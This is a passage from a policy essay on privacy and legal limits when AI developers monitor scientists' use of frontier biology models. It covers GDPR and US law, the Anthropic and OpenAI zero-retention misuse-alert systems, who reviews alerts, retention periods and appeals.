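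The Act doesn't generally cover prompts that the developer collects from its own service, and no general federal law covers automated decisions. Some states regulate automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, but access to an AI model doesn't obviously fit those categories. In practice, an American scientist depends heavily on the contract and on the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

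The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for handling personal data and limits them to the data they need for a stated purpose. It also lets private companies use criminal records only where EU or national law authorizes it. A developer can't run daily arrest checks on a biologist in Belgium without that authorization, even if a supplier is willing to provide the records and the biologist has signed a consent form. The developer therefore probably can't use continuous evaluation, as the US government defines it, for most European users.

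Usage monitoring is easier to justify under the GDPR because it concerns the service the scientist is using. But the regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human involvement and contest the result. Whether losing access to a biology model is significant enough probably depends on how much the scientist's work relies on the model.

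Adding a human reviewer who always agrees with the software may not solve the problem. In 2023 the EU's top court held that a German company's production of a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have a legal problem if its reviewers approved every suspension that the software suggested.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that healthcare, legal and financial organizations couldn't adopt Anthropic's strongest models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This seems to overstate the law, since the GDPR doesn't prohibit a company from storing data for 30 days. But a hospital would have to justify the storage, update its contracts and explain the arrangement to its patients, and many hospitals would reasonably decide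 that the model wasn't worth the effort.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded to these complaints in September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system intended to satisfy businesses that wanted zero data retention while still letting Anthropic compare requests over time to look for misuse. Under zero data retention, a developer stores neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request.

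It works in roughly this way:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and its own rules on who can open the data.
2. Prompts and answers go into that storage.
3. Automated systems examine a rolling window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials.
4. If they find a worrying pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
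5. The customer's staff collect the alert, look at the stored conversations if they need to, and decide what to do.

According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations, and nobody uses the data to train models or classifiers. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for storage. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, many of whom wanted their own people to review flags because strict rules govern who may see material such as drug-safety reports.

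Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on November 24 that the system had entered public beta. Eligible organizations can use it through Anthropic's platform and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come. Before the beta, Anthropic let eligible cybersecurity customers who already had zero retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. Biologists had at least as much reason to want such an exception, but the company's page about the model didn't mention one for them.

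The system also doesn't cover Anthropic's file storage service or its tool for running code. If a scientist uploads an unpublished genome to the file service, Anthropic keeps the copy under its ordinary terms, and the software may not warn her. The company also reserves a general right to retain flagged content, even for customers with zero retention. This seems to conflict with a design in which flagged conversations stay with the customer, so a careful institution should ask in writing which rule applies.

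OpenAI has a similar system, called Private Safety Processing. When OpenAI previewed it in August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic announced its own version less than two weeks later. The biggest remaining difference is who is told about an alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns its category and severity and can decide whether to act. Under Anthropic's system, the flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

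### When the reviewer employs the suspect

Letting the customer review flags protects the customer's secrets, but the customer may not want to find anything wrong. A university that discovers a malicious scientist could lose grants, its reputation, and perhaps its access to the model. In a small company, the person who receives the alerts might be the founder whose conversations caused them. Jack Teixeira's unit had seen enough to report him properly, but the people who knew the most chose not to.

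Customers also have to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security points out. This will be much harder for a research institute with 30 employees than for a large bank.

Suppose monitoring flags 90% of malicious users, but only half of institutions investigate properly. Institutions would follow up on only 45% of malicious users. If the developer could see each alert's severity and whether anyone had resolved it, it could pursue the serious ones that institutions ignored. If it followed up on 80% of the flagged users whom institutions missed, the total would rise to 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 81%. The developer would need to read prompts only if the institution failed to give a satisfactory answer. For high-risk biology, this seems clearly better than leaving everything to the institution.

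Developers could also require each institution to name two people to receive alerts, at least one from outside the scientist's department and with no stake in the grant. For the most serious alerts, an independent biologist bound by confidentiality could read the conversations. Scientists would lose a little privacy in these cases, but an alert about a possible pandemic virus is a good reason for outside review.

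Employer review also reduces scientists' privacy. Zero data retention stops the AI company from keeping the logs, but the institution may still keep them. If it stores them in its own cloud under its own rules, a manager might use them to see who works slowly, who is looking for another job or who has asked about whistleblower protections. Many scientists would rather have a stranger at the AI company read their prompts than their head of department. The contract should limit the institution to using the logs for safety and security, and the institution should record who opens them, as Anthropic does with its own reviewers.

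### Retention limits, training bans and appeals

A short retention period limits the damage from a leak. If a scientist uses a model at a steady rate, a thief would get about 12 times as much from a year of logs as from 30 days of them. The developer could keep the text for a month and a short record of topics for longer, so that gradual changes in a project are easier to see. However, a record such as "spent March on coronavirus entry" might be enough to tip off a rival.

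A court can also override a promise to delete data. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted them as possible evidence. Customers with zero data retention were exempt. Deleting data promptly, or never holding it, protects researchers better than promising to keep it safe.

Banning the use of approved scientists' data for training is an easier decision. It removes the fear that a model will repeat an unpublished idea to a competitor, and monitoring still works. But if the ban also covers classifiers, as it does under Anthropic's new system, the developer can't use conversations that institutions have cleared to reduce future false alarms. Institutions could volunteer cleared examples after removing anything secret, and scientists tired of false alarms might be glad to help.

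Appeals can also reduce privacy. Under OpenAI's system, a customer who disputes a decision can choose to share relevant content with the company. Although this is fair in principle, a scientist may have to reveal a secret project to show that she did nothing wrong. An independent reviewer would help here too. Institutions could also vouch for scientists, as Feldman and colleagues suggest, since the biosafety office may be able to confirm a project without describing it.

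The scientist should also be able to appeal, not just the customer. If a university decides that defending a postdoc isn't worth the trouble, she should still be able to learn why she lost access and correct a mistake. If a warning might help a real attacker destroy evidence, the developer can delay telling her, but it should tell her once the investigation ends.

### Is reading prompts less intrusive than investigating lives?

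Defenders of usage monitoring can argue that it is the less intrusive option. It covers one tool a scientist chose to use for work, and it doesn't require anyone to ask about her marriage, debts or medication. It also works the same way for scientists in every country.

A developer learns very little about a researcher from a record search that finds nothing, whereas usage monitoring records everything she types. People think out loud with AI models, trying out bad ideas, admitting what they don't understand and complaining about colleagues. Some scientists would find a monthly automated check for arrests less embarrassing than having these conversations monitored.

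Record searches may lead people to examine fewer users. At the government's rate of new alerts, a program with 10,000 users would produce about 452 alerts a year, compared with 1,200 false flags from the monthly usage test.

But those reviews would be much less likely to find anything. In the earlier examples, a developer that reviewed every arrest would look into about 1,000 innocent people for each malicious user it found, while the yearly usage test would flag about 56. Both figures rest on invented accuracy rates, but usage monitoring would have to be almost 18 times worse than assumed before it disturbed as many innocent people for each malicious user found. Its mistakes are also easier to justify to the person affected, because they concern how she used the model.

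The argument for monitoring prompts is strong if the monitoring covers only the work that needs elevated access. A developer can give each scientist a separate account or workspace for the approved project and tell her to use an ordinary one for everything else. The reviewers would then not see her job applications or her complaints about the department, and the software would misclassify fewer irrelevant questions.
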